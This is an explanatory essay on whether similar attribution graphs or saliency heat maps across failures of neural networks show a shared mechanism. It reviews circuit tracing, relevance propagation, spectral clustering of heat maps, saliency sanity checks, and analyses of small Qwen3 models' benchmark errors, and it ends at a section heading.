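# Whether similar attribution graphs show that different model failures share a mechanism

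## What an attribution graph shows, and what a shared mechanism would be

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a neural network arrived at one output. Its nodes are pieces of the input and internal parts of the network, and each edge carries an estimate of how much one node contributed to the next. The graphs come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what neural networks do from the computation inside them. Many of the early examples explain things a language model gets right, such as completing an acronym or adding two numbers. Researchers now draw them for failures as well. When several failures have similar graphs, people may infer that a single fault produced them all. Developers have good reason to hope so, since a repair for one failure would then carry over to the others.

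*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that asked for a travel plan for Japan in Shakespearean style, without any commas. Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, began with "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma. The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against that choice, but in the attribution it did not. Tan and colleagues label this pattern "underweight relevant tokens". In a hypothetical second failure, a programming task asks for numbers in ascending order, but the model writes code that leaves them unsorted, and the words "ascending order" get almost no weight in the attribution.

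Both graphs show almost no influence flowing from the instruction in the prompt to the output. The model may have one weak mechanism for carrying instructions forward, which lost both instructions. Or it may never have picked up the comma rule, while the sorting rule reached the middle layers intact but the later layers didn't use it. Either explanation would produce the same gap in the graphs.

### Tokens, layers, heads and features

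Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the vector at every token position. Researchers call the running total the residual stream.

Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. The attention block has several heads, which move information between positions. For each position, a head computes how strongly to attend to each earlier position, then copies over a transformed version of each earlier vector in proportion to that strength. The MLP block transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more probable.

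Heads and MLP blocks, the components of a transformer, each play many unrelated roles across different texts, and even a single neuron inside an MLP block often responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore train a finer-grained description of the model, made of features. A feature is a learned unit that responds to a recognisable pattern, such as the word "digital" or a request for an acronym. Only a small share of features is active at any moment.

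### Building a graph from a replacement model

The AI company Anthropic developed the best-known way of building a graph out of features. The method, described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), starts with training a cross-layer transcoder, a large set of features that learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP blocks accurately while keeping few features active. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLP blocks with these features gives a "replacement model". For an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, and its replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on half of a set of test prompts.

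Matching half the time is not enough to explain a particular output, so the researchers next fit the replacement to a single prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record every head's attention pattern. They hold those patterns constant, along with the denominators that the model uses to normalise its vectors. They then add an error term for whatever the features fail to reconstruct. The result reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly on that prompt. But this agreement is built in, and Ameisen and colleagues point out that it does not guarantee that the replacement uses the same mechanism as the original. They compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

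With attention and normalisation frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activation of the source on this prompt and w(s→t) sums all the linear paths that connect the two, through the residual stream and through the frozen heads. The edges coming into a feature add up to its total input before the activation threshold. Besides features, the graph has nodes for the input tokens, for the candidate outputs and for the errors. Error nodes have outgoing edges and no incoming ones.

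Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges, so pruning comes next. The algorithm takes the absolute value of every edge, rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to one, and adds up the strength of all paths of every length:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where A is now the rescaled matrix of edges and I the identity matrix. From B it reads off how much each node influences the output, directly or through others, and it keeps the nodes that together account for about 80% of that influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and costs about 20% of the behaviour explained. The threshold is a matter of choice. For one acronym prompt, a threshold of 0.95 left 236 nodes and the default of 0.8 left 55. Finally a person groups features with similar roles into "supernodes" by hand, because no automated grouping that the team tried was good enough.

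Ameisen and colleagues tested how well such a graph predicts what happens in the real model. On 20 prompts, they removed features one at a time and compared the effect on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72. The agreement was worse over longer distances. When they disturbed the original model and its fitted replacement in the same way, the two responded similarly one layer later, but the discrepancies compounded with each further layer.

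### Building a graph from a wrong token and a right one

The second method needs no trained features, and it suits failures because it starts from a comparison. Tan and colleagues take the wrong token that the model produced and a correct alternative, and they ask what accounts for the difference between the two logits:

Δℓ = ℓ(wrong) − ℓ(right) = h · (u(wrong) − u(right)).

Here h is the vector at the last token position after the last layer, and the model uses the vectors u(wrong) and u(right) to turn h into a logit for each token. In the Japan example, the wrong token is the comma and the right one is " and". A positive Δℓ means that the wrong token is more probable than the right one, and a difference of 1 makes it about 2.7 times as probable. The subtraction cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as a general tendency to continue the sentence, so the explanation leaves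 it out.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) then divides Δℓ among the parts of the model, working backwards from the output. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules. In a linear layer, each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution in the forward pass. Suppose two inputs contribute 6 and −2 to a unit, giving it a value of 4. If the unit has relevance 2, the inputs receive 3 and −1. An activation function passes relevance back unchanged.

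Attention is harder to handle because a head multiplies two computed quantities, the attention weights and the content they carry. Older versions of LRP treat the weights as constants and assign all the relevance to the content, much as Anthropic's method does. Tan and colleagues use a newer variant, AttnLRP, which assigns half to each. The weights' half is passed back to the vectors from which the head computed its scores, so the total includes part of the reason the head attended where it did. The drawback of AttnLRP is that relevance no longer adds up exactly from layer to layer.

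Tan and colleagues build a coarse graph from these numbers. It has one node for each token position at each layer, and the node's value is the relevance summed over the whole vector there. To find edges, they take the relevance signal at a later node, propagate it back to an earlier layer, and measure how much arrives at each position. They drop nodes whose relevance is below 0.01 in absolute value, keep the strongest edges that together make up 85% of the total for each pair of layers, and discard everything without a path to the final prediction. They chose a coarse graph because some of their prompts are longer than 10,000 tokens, and a graph of individual neurons would often be impossible to compute.

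### What the graphs leave out

The most serious omission in Anthropic's original graphs comes from frozen attention. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answered B, and the graph correctly traced this answer to the letter B in the list of options. This explains almost nothing, because the graph omits the interesting step, how the model came to attend to that option. They write that this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

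Two failures could match under such a method even if they had different causes. Suppose a model wrongly answers B to two questions. In the first, it represented the wrong option as correct, and in the second, it picked out the right option but attached the wrong letter to it. Both graphs would run from the letter B in the prompt to the letter B in the answer.

In a later extension, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) recover some of the missing step. They break each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the position that attends and one at the position attended to, and record which heads carried each edge. On the same multiple-choice question, they found that the relevant heads responded to "correct answer" features on option B, and that moving those features to another option changed the model's answer.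 The extension explains scores one position at a time, but positions compete for attention, so an analyst still has to look by hand for why a head gave the other positions less attention.

AttnLRP does not freeze attention, but the graphs that Tan and colleagues draw from it lose other detail. Each node holds one number for an entire vector. If some dimensions of the vector contribute 5 towards the wrong token and others contribute 5 towards the right one, the node's value is zero and pruning removes it. Entirely different dimensions may also produce the same value in two nodes. An edge between two positions does not identify the head that carried the information.

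Error nodes are a different kind of gap because they mark where the explanation stops. Ameisen and colleagues applied their method to a model's refusal of a request for malware written in scrambled capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. In a joint review by researchers from five organizations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that error nodes prevent them from tracing important circuits in many cases. The problem may well be worse for failures than for successes, since the model and the transcoder are both likely to do badly on unusual inputs. Two failure graphs can therefore have all the same named features while their error nodes stand for different computations.

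Pruning removes weak paths, and many weak paths can add up to a strong effect. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when a question mentions something familiar. Explaining why the model made up an answer requires explaining why these features were inactive, but the graph doesn't show them. This omission matters for failure analysis because many failures consist of a check or rule not taking effect.

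All of this makes a match between two graphs less informative than it looks. Two graphs can also differ even though the mechanism is the same, because transcoders tend to split one concept into many narrow features, and different features can do the same job in different graphs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Lindsey and colleagues call attribution graphs "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model added 57 and 39 without showing its general method for addition.

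### Ablation, interchange, necessity and sufficiency

An attribution graph gives a hypothesis about what caused an output, which researchers can test by changing something inside the model. In ablation, they remove a part's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input, and measure what changes. In an interchange intervention, also called activation patching, they replace an internal activation on one input with the activation from another input to test whether the two activations play the same role.

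Interchange is the more informative of the two for finding out what a part represents. For example, we might hypothesize that certain activations represent the last digit of the first number in an addition. To test this, we can run the model on 36 + 59 and on 42 + 59, then copy those activations from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the model should output 91, the sum of 32 and 59. General disruption would be unlikely to produce 91, since it is not the answer to either original problem.

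In a simpler experiment on 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues set the features for a final digit of 6 to the negative of their usual value, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The last digit changed but the sum stayed roughly the same size, which fits their claim that the model computes the two along separate paths. They warn against reading too much into the exact number, since doing the same to the 9 gave 91.

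A part is *necessary* for an output if ablating the part removes the output. It is *sufficient* if it produces the output with the rest of the model ablated, or if transplanting its activation into a run that would have ended differently produces the output. Both come in degrees. A part can contribute to an output without being necessary if another path has the same effect in parallel. Kamath and colleagues suspect that when they suppress one attention head, a later head sometimes compensates. A part can also be necessary for two failures only because it is necessary for every output, like the first step, which turns tokens into vectors.

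Ablating part of the model may stop it from producing the wrong token without making it produce the right one. An intervention repairs a failure only if it pushes Δℓ below zero, no third token becomes the most likely, and the model goes on to answer correctly.

### Five things that "the same mechanism" can mean

Someone who says that two failures have the same mechanism may be making any of five claims:

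1. The model misweighted the same kind of input in both.
2. The same components were active.
3. The same features were active.
4. The model computed the same internal variable, by the same parts.
5. The same intervention repairs both.

A label like "underweight relevant tokens" means that the model misweighted its input, which describes the end of a process: how much a word counted in the final choice. In the example of the comma and the unsorted list, suppose the model never picked up the comma rule from the prompt, but picked up the sorting rule and didn't use it. The label would fit both failures, even though the model had formed a variable for "sort the result" and none for "avoid commas". Strengthening the attention to the instruction might then fix the travel plan but would do nothing for the code. How strongly the attribution highlights the word "commas" cannot settle whether this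 is what happened.

Shared components provide little more evidence of a shared mechanism, because a component has many roles. Kamath and colleagues label heads by their role on the prompt at hand and do not generally expect a head to have only that role elsewhere. For example, a head could be prominent in two failures because it copies a wrong name into the answer in the first and copies the correct date in the second, where other parts of the model outweigh it. The variable differs between the two cases, and ablating the head could fix the first failure but would make the second worse.

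Two failures can share features without sharing a mechanism, although shared features look like stronger evidence because a feature has a readable meaning. In the acronym example in *Circuit Tracing*, the model had to abbreviate "The National Digital Analytics Group", and three features were active on "Digital", each responding to that word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the task. In a question about digital cameras, the same three features might be active because of the topic. If the model got both wrong, the graphs would share features, but the faults would be in different variables, the first letter in one case and the subject in the other, so correcting one would not correct the other.

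*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares the graphs of differently worded prompts that call for the same answer, and finds that the graphs share more features than chance would produce. It treats as a separate question whether a feature that appears in two graphs belongs to the same functional group in both. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) combines graphs by aligning concepts across 20 inattentive responses that small models gave to people who disclosed suicidal thoughts. It says the resulting graphs show which concepts recur, "not causal mechanisms".

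An analyst can establish the first three claims by inspection, but even together they don't show that the two failures share a variable or a repair. Showing either requires interventions, and neither is enough on its own. A model might use the same parts to compute the last digit correctly in two sums, but get both sums wrong elsewhere for different reasons. Conversely, a blunt intervention such as amplifying the whole instruction might fix both the travel plan and the sorting code even if their faults differ. A shared mechanism, in the useful sense, therefore means that the same internal parts do the same job in both cases, so that one intervention on them changes both in the way predicted.

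### How much a resemblance is worth

None of this makes resemblance worthless. It is evidence, and its strength depends on how often graphs look alike when the mechanism is different. Bayes' rule puts this in terms of odds:

odds of a shared mechanism after seeing the resemblance = odds before × P(resemblance if shared) / P(resemblance if not shared).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. To use invented numbers, suppose that one in five pairs of failures shares a mechanism, so the prior probability is 0.2, and that 90% of those pairs have similar graphs.

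| Pairs without a shared mechanism that look alike anyway | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a shared mechanism after seeing a resemblance |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.69 |
| 2.5% | 36 | 0.90 |

In the first row, similar graphs raise the probability of a shared mechanism only from 0.20 to 0.27. In the second, they make a shared mechanism more likely than not. Pairs of failures that share a mechanism have similar graphs equally often in every row, so the results differ only because of how often unrelated failures have similar graphs.

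That base rate is probably high. Some similarities come from the method. When Tan and colleagues plot how relevance builds up at the final token, every curve rises from the first layer to the last by construction, and a trait that every graph has gives a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. Other similarities come from the prompts, since two questions in the same format will share tokens, positions and formatting features whatever error the model makes. Broad labels raise the rate further, because far more pairs of failures will both involve a neglected instruction than will have the same features joined by the same edges.

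Requiring a closer match lowers the base rate, but it also lowers the 90%, since the "during" prompts show that cases with a common job can fail to share features. If only half of the pairs that truly share a mechanism passed a strict test, and 10% of the others did, the likelihood ratio would be 5 and the probability of a shared mechanism would be 0.56. An analyst also can't multiply the ratios for several similarities as though they were independent, because two graphs with the same prompt template will tend to agree in tokens, layers and overall shape for that reason alone.

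*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* compares overlap with chance, but that does not supply the missing number either, because exceeding random overlap is a weak test. The comparison that matters is with failures whose mechanisms are known to differ. It also helps to compare each failure with a matched success, an input of similar length, format and subject that the model answers correctly. If a failure's graph looks just like that of its matched success, whatever two such failures have in common probably comes from their prompts.

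## Grouping the heat maps of image classifiers

Before attribution graphs existed, researchers were already grouping similar explanations of image classifiers' decisions to find common causes. These explanations were heat maps, which score each pixel by how much it contributed to the classifier's choice of label. A heat map is simpler than an attribution graph because it shows only the input, not the parts of the model between input and output.

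The best-known case comes from Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually watching his trainer's reactions. The researchers looked for classifiers that similarly reach the right answer from a cue unrelated to the task. They compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that summarises the local patterns in several areas of an image and passes the summaries to a linear model.

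The network and the Fisher vector classifier were almost equally good at recognising horses. Their average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one, was 81.6% and 80.5% respectively. Nobody could have told from these scores that the two worked differently.

### Spectral relevance analysis

Lapuschkin and colleagues call their grouping method spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. They apply it to all the test images of one class, such as "horse", in five steps:

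1. Compute a heat map for each image by layer-wise relevance propagation, carried all the way back to the pixels.
2. Shrink the heat maps to the same small size, here a grid of 20 × 20 cells, by adding up the relevance in each cell.
3. Build a similarity graph by linking each heat map to the few others that are closest to it.
4. Find clusters in this graph from its eigenvalues.
5. Look at the heat maps in each cluster and work out what they have in common.

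The fourth step gives the method its name. Let w(i,j) be 1 if maps i and j have a link and 0 if they don't, and let W be the matrix of these numbers. D is the diagonal matrix that counts the links of each map. The graph Laplacian is L = D − W. If a vector v assigns a number to every map, then

(Lv)ᵢ = Σⱼ w(i,j) · (vᵢ − vⱼ).

Suppose the graph consists of groups with no links between them. A vector that is 1 on one group and 0 elsewhere makes every term of this sum zero, because any two linked maps have the same value. Each group therefore contributes one eigenvalue of exactly zero. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so their eigenvalues are only close to zero, and the analyst looks for a sudden jump in the sequence of eigenvalues. The number of eigenvalues before the jump is an estimate of the number of groups. A standard clustering algorithm then uses the eigenvectors to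 assign each map to a group.

This procedure treats two heat maps as similar if their relevance lies in the same places. A cue that always appears in the same corner will therefore produce a tight cluster, while one that moves around the image may produce none. A cue also won't stand out if the classifier uses it on every image. For example, the Fisher vector classifier recognised boats by the water around them in almost all cases, and its heat maps for boats formed only one or two weakly separated groups in addition to the main one.

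### The source tag on the horse pictures

The Fisher vector classifier's heat maps for horses fell into four clusters. In one, the relevance was on the horse and rider, and in another it was on hurdles and other objects from riding competitions. In the other two, one of portrait and one of landscape pictures, it was on a source tag, a small copyright watermark near the bottom of the image. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this watermark, which came from an online collection of horse photographs.

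The researchers had already noticed the tag while looking through heat maps by hand, so SpRAy recovered a cue they knew about. They also clustered the raw images and the network's heat maps for the same images, and neither produced separate groups for the tag. This is evidence that the resemblance came from the Fisher vector classifier and not just from the pictures. However, the researchers used different propagation rules for the two models, so the comparison between them is imperfect.

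To test whether the tag mattered, they edited it out of a horse picture. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output barely changed. They then added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, and the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse. The classifier therefore relied on the tag, though the meadow may also have contributed to the second result.

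These edits cover only a few example images. For a broader check, Lapuschkin and colleagues split the horse pictures by whether they had the tag. The Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses in the tagged pictures than in the untagged ones, while the network did about equally well on both.

The hurdles show how a split like this can mislead. Both classifiers did better on pictures with hurdles, but the network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider. Horses photographed in mid-jump tend to face the camera and fill a tall, narrow part of the frame, which may be what helped the network. Editing the cue in a picture avoids this problem because it leaves the pose unchanged.

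### A cue that the clusters did reveal

SpRAy did reveal a cue used by the network that inspecting heat maps by hand for all 20 classes had missed. In one small cluster of aeroplane heat maps, the relevance lay along the top and bottom borders of the image. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edges. For planes in flight, this usually produced smooth strips of blue.

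The cluster suggested that the network was treating a smooth border as evidence of an aeroplane. The researchers tested this hypothesis by padding the same photographs in other ways. Averaged over all the aeroplane pictures, every alternative lowered the aeroplane score. Random noise lowered it the most, and plain sky-blue strips lowered it much less. On photographs of other things, sky-blue strips raised the aeroplane score, while noise lowered it. This is stronger evidence than the horse edits, because it covers every test image and the effect depends on the kind of border in the way the hypothesis predicts. The border was only a contributing cue, and the network still recognised most aeroplanes mainly from the aeroplane itself.

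In both cases the researchers changed the image but not the classifier. Their experiments show that certain predictions depended on the same cue, but not that the same internal parts processed it. The two tag clusters illustrate this difference. The Fisher vector classifier summarises eight overlapping areas of the image separately, so a tag in a portrait picture and one in a landscape picture might affect the final decision through partly different numbers. SpRAy would probably separate the two kinds of picture either way, because the tag occupies a different part of the frame.

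### Heat maps that barely depend on the model

Clustering heat maps makes sense only if the maps reflect what the model does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some popular kinds of heat map (also called saliency maps) hardly do. In each of two tests, they destroyed something the model had learned and checked whether the map changed.

The weight-randomisation test replaces a model's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down to the input. After each stage, the heat map is redrawn and compared with the original. The largest model tested was Inception v3, a network for recognising objects in photographs, which was randomised in 17 stages. The label-randomisation test trains a new model on the same images with their labels shuffled. By memorising the shuffled labels, the new model reproduced more than 95%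 of them, but it did no better than chance on new images. A heat map that explains how the original model recognises things should look different for the new one.

| Kind of heat map | How it scores a pixel | Result with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | By how much a small change in the pixel changes the output | Map changed |
| Grad-CAM | By the last convolutional layer's activations, weighted by their gradients | Map changed |
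| Gradient × input | By the gradient times the pixel's value | Signs changed, outline remained |
| Integrated gradients | By gradients summed between a blank image and the real one, times the pixel's difference from blank | Signs changed, outline remained |
| Guided backpropagation | By the gradient, but with negative values set to zero at each layer on the way back | Hardly any change |
| Guided Grad-CAM | By the product of Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation | Hardly any change |

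The label test gave similar results. When the model had been trained only on shuffled labels, gradient maps changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit.

Multiplying by the input explains the mixed results in the middle of the table. If an image has four pixels with values 0, 0, 5 and 1, gradients of 3, −2, 1 and −1 give scores of 0, 0, 5 and −1. A model with different weights might have gradients of −1, 4, −2 and 2, which give scores of 0, 0, −10 and 2. The two sets of gradients have little in common, but both maps are blank at the first two pixels and strongest at the third. If the signs are ignored, the maps differ only in scale. In the experiments on Inception v3, a bird's outline was still visible after several stages of randomisation, even though the correlation between the signed scores had dropped to about zero almost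 immediately.

Guided backpropagation fails for a different reason, which Adebayo and colleagues relate to edge detection. They analyse a network with a single convolutional layer, which applies one small filter across the whole image. In a uniform region, the same units are active around every pixel, so all the pixels get the same score. The scores change at an edge because the pattern of active units changes there, even if the filter is random. An ordinary edge detector, which involves no model, produces pictures very similar to some of these heat maps.

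An edge detector would outline the source tag on every tagged horse picture, so clustering its output might well group those pictures together. The cluster would be the same for the Fisher vector classifier, which used the tag, and for the network, which didn't. For any pair of images, the maps would look equally alike whether or not the model treated the images the same way, so their similarity would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and be no evidence of a shared mechanism.

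Adebayo and colleagues did not test relevance propagation. They note that one version of it is equivalent to gradient × input in certain simple networks, but Lapuschkin and colleagues used other rules for their network, and the Fisher vector classifier is not one of those simple networks. The tag clusters appeared for only one of the two classifiers, which is the best evidence that Lapuschkin and colleagues' heat maps reflected the model.

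### Objections to the randomisation tests

The results of these tests depend on the images as well as the method. In a photograph with one prominent object, a good explanation and an edge detector will both highlight that object, so a map that stays the same under randomisation could still be right about the trained model. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tried a version of the weight test with several objects in each image, only one of which determined the label. For example, one model learned to name the digit in the image and another to name the shape. Maps for the trained models highlighted the relevant object and differed from maps for a random model. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version, and the paper concludes that the test gives no reason to prefer either.

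This objection weakens the general case against guided backpropagation, but it also shows that clustering can mislead when every image contains a single object in the middle. Almost any method should produce similar heat maps for such images. A horse picture with a tag, by contrast, gives the classifier two separate cues, and a heat map can show which one mattered.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises tests that randomise a network's weights from the output layer downwards. The lower layers keep their trained weights until late in these tests, so they continue to detect the same edges and textures. A heat map that still resembles the original after the first few stages may therefore reflect something the network learned.

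Passing is also weak evidence, because a map of pure noise would be different every time and so would pass. Adebayo and colleagues therefore present their tests as a way to rule methods out. Researchers still use the weight test, and sometimes infer more from a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new method and finds little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation. It takes this as a sign that the maps highlight what the model uses, but the result shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

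### Later tests of clustering as a detector

The horse and aeroplane cases don't show how often clustering finds a spurious cue. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tried SpRAy on nine versions of five image datasets, each with a known misleading cue. In most versions, very few images broke the link between cue and label, with as few as eight training images in a group. They tried heat maps from different layers and several clustering algorithms, and also sorted images by eye from plots of the clusters. In four of the nine versions they could not get usable groups. These included both versions of a hair-colour task in which the misleading cue was the person's gender, which a classifier has to infer from features such as beard, chin and make-up. For some of the other datasets, they found acceptable clusters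 only after extensive tuning, and they doubt that someone who didn't already know the cue could have found them.

Delzer and Bender also used the clusters to repair the classifiers, with inconsistent results. One classifier judged the maturity of ovarian follicles but relied too much on their size. A repair method that penalises sensitivity to the cue raised its average accuracy across groups from 72.5% to 79.8% when given the true labels for size, but lowered it to 68.8% when given labels from SpRAy. On a synthetic dataset of coloured squares, the same method worked better with SpRAy's labels (86.8%) than with the true ones (79.6%). They attribute the inconsistency mainly to validation sets with only two images in the smallest groups. Bender also helped to develop a rival repair method that needs no such labels, and it performed best overall in the study.

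## Failures of small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks

To look for common patterns in language model failures, Tan and colleagues collected wrong answers from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on four benchmarks. They explained each failure they could analyse by the contrast between a wrong token and a right one. Two people then sorted the explanations by hand under a few labels, and a clustering algorithm grouped some of the graphs. Most of the failures look alike under the labels, but the clusters change completely depending on the property used to form them.

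### Four benchmarks and a strict filter

IFEval contains prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. GAIA2 gives a model tasks that take many steps in simulated apps, including a calendar and a file system. MATH contains competition math problems, and EvalPlus runs tests on short programs that the model writes.

| Benchmark | Models | Failures collected | Share kept for analysis | Average length in tokens |
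|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Qwen3-0.6B, 1.7B and 4B | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| GAIA2 | Qwen3-4B | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
| MATH | Qwen3-0.6B | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| EvalPlus | Qwen3-0.6B | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

The researchers kept a failure only if they could reduce it to a choice between two tokens. To find the wrong token, they asked four large language models to identify the first token that made the answer go wrong, and people then checked the majority's choice. On GAIA2, this was the first token that committed the Qwen3 model to an action that could not succeed, such as writing to a folder it had not yet located. At least two of the four models chose exactly the same token in 56% of cases on MATH, 57% on EvalPlus and 74% on IFEval. If choices up to three tokens apart count as agreement, the figures rise to 87–89%.

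They chose the right token from the failing model's ten most likely tokens at that position, taking the highest-ranked one that would plausibly have led to a more correct answer. If there was none, they searched the top ten of a larger Qwen3 model, and if that also failed, they chose a token by hand. The exact choice seems to matter little. When they tried three alternatives for each of 12 failures, an average of 7.5 of the ten tokens that contributed most stayed the same.

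Most of the excluded failures were removed because no alternative token met the requirement that the answer could recover after the swap. This excluded about two thirds of the failures on IFEval and GAIA2 and over a third on MATH and EvalPlus. On EvalPlus, another 43% had no identifiable first wrong token, perhaps because a program can be wrong because of something it leaves out. Smaller numbers were excluded because the model never stopped writing or the difference between the two logits did not meet a threshold.

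The remaining failures, about one in five overall, are those the model could have avoided by choosing a different token at a single point, so they are already alike in this respect before anyone draws a graph. A model that doesn't know how to solve a problem will probably go wrong again a few tokens after the swap, so the sample probably contains few failures of that kind. Even if all the analysed failures had the same cause, this would be little evidence about the other four fifths.

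There is some evidence that many reasoning failures have no such turning point. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, measured how uncertain models were about each token as they reasoned in writing, and trained a classifier to predict from this whether the final answer would be wrong. They gave the classifier longer and longer openings of the text. For some combinations of model and dataset, an early part predicted failure better than the whole text did, which they interpret as the model committing to a wrong path. For others, no opening did better than the full text, and uncertainty built up throughout. This division into two types correctly predicted the results in 20 of 23 combinations. The opening that best predicts failure does not necessarily end at a wrong token, and the results describe whole datasets rather than single answers. Still, a filter that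 requires one decisive token would probably select failures of the first type more often. Tan and colleagues list errors that accumulate over several steps as a problem for future work.

### What the attributions showed

The Shakespearean travel plan, where Qwen3-0.6B wrongly wrote a comma, is one of the failures that passed the filter. In a heat map over the words of the prompt, negative relevance marks the words that count against the wrong token. The word "commas" had no negative relevance in Qwen3-0.6B, but it had clear negative relevance in Qwen3-4B, which handles this case correctly.

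Tan and colleagues label this failure "underweight relevant tokens". They also use the opposite label, "overweight irrelevant tokens", which fits a failure from EvalPlus. The task was to return the even digits between two numbers, which could come in either order. After "for num in range", Qwen3-0.6B wrote "(a", whereas "(min" would have allowed for the larger number coming first. The characters "(a" in the prompt had a high attribution score in Qwen3-0.6B and a much lower one in Qwen3-8B. Tan and colleagues gave some failures both labels.

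Underweighting was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. Among 20 IFEval failures of Qwen3-0.6B, 70% had only this label, 5% had only the opposite label and 25% had both. The models answered IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus questions without first reasoning in a separate "thinking" passage. When the researchers switched thinking on for IFEval, the share with underweighting alone fell to 58%.

The heat map did not explain other failures, so the researchers turned to the graph. In one, Qwen3-0.6B had to repeat a request word for word and then suggest names for a tonic in double angle brackets. The model repeated the request correctly but then wrote "First", the next word of the prompt, instead of opening a bracket. The bracket and the word "brackets" both counted substantially against "First", which still scored 5.25 logits higher than the bracket, making it about 190 times as probable.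 In the graph, the relevance of the bracket jumped from 6.7 to 14.0 at layer 16 and briefly exceeded that of "First", but "First" gained more over the following layers.

On MATH, many failures remained unexplained even with a graph. In one, Qwen3-0.6B had written that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, then ranked 0 above the correct next digit, 1. An explanation would have to show how the model computed the power, but a graph with a single number for each token position and layer is too coarse for that. Tan and colleagues describe their method as informative in some cases but not universally applicable.

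### Does "underweight relevant tokens" name a mechanism?

A word in the prompt is relevant if it bears on the right answer. So whenever the prompt contains everything the model needs and the model still gets the answer wrong, something relevant has counted for too little. The label therefore comes close to restating that the model failed, which may be why it is so common on tasks as different as following instructions and writing code. It does exclude some failures, such as the tonic example, where the relevant words had plenty of weight but the model still got the answer wrong.

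But the label doesn't explain why the weight was missing. The model may have missed or ignored the ban on commas, or the ban may have made commas more likely. Averaged over the IFEval failures, the instruction part of the prompt had no negative relevance in Qwen3-0.6B, which is compatible with some words of an instruction making the forbidden output more likely.

This does seem to happen. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts that each have a natural one-word completion, such as "The chemical symbol for gold is". He ran each prompt with and without an instruction not to use that word, and compared the word's probability in the two runs. The model's most likely answer broke the ban on 624 of the prompts:

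| Effect of the ban on the word's probability | Share of the 624 failures |
|---|---|
| Raised it | 27% |
| Lowered it by more than 0.1, but not enough | 40% |
| Lowered it by 0.1 or less, or left it unchanged | 33% |

These failures may well need different repairs, even though someone looking from outside could describe them all as a ban with too little weight. Rana suggests that not naming the word ("do not mention any cities" instead of "do not say Paris") should help when the ban raises the word's probability, but expects it not to help when the ban is too weak. He did not test this. The cut-off of 0.1 is also a choice, and the groups are defined by how a probability changed, so each could contain several mechanisms.

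Rana also used activation patching on 125 failures and 125 successes, replacing the residual stream at the answer position, one layer at a time, with its value from the run without the ban. Patching the last layers raised the probability of the forbidden word by up to 0.38 in the successes and lowered it by up to 0.15 in the failures. The same layers therefore carried the effect of the ban in both groups, but in opposite directions. Part of this difference follows from the definition of a failure, which requires the forbidden word to have a high probability under the ban. Even so, the result is a reason not to conclude that two outputs have the same cause just because the decisive activity occurs in the same layers.

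### How well the annotators agreed

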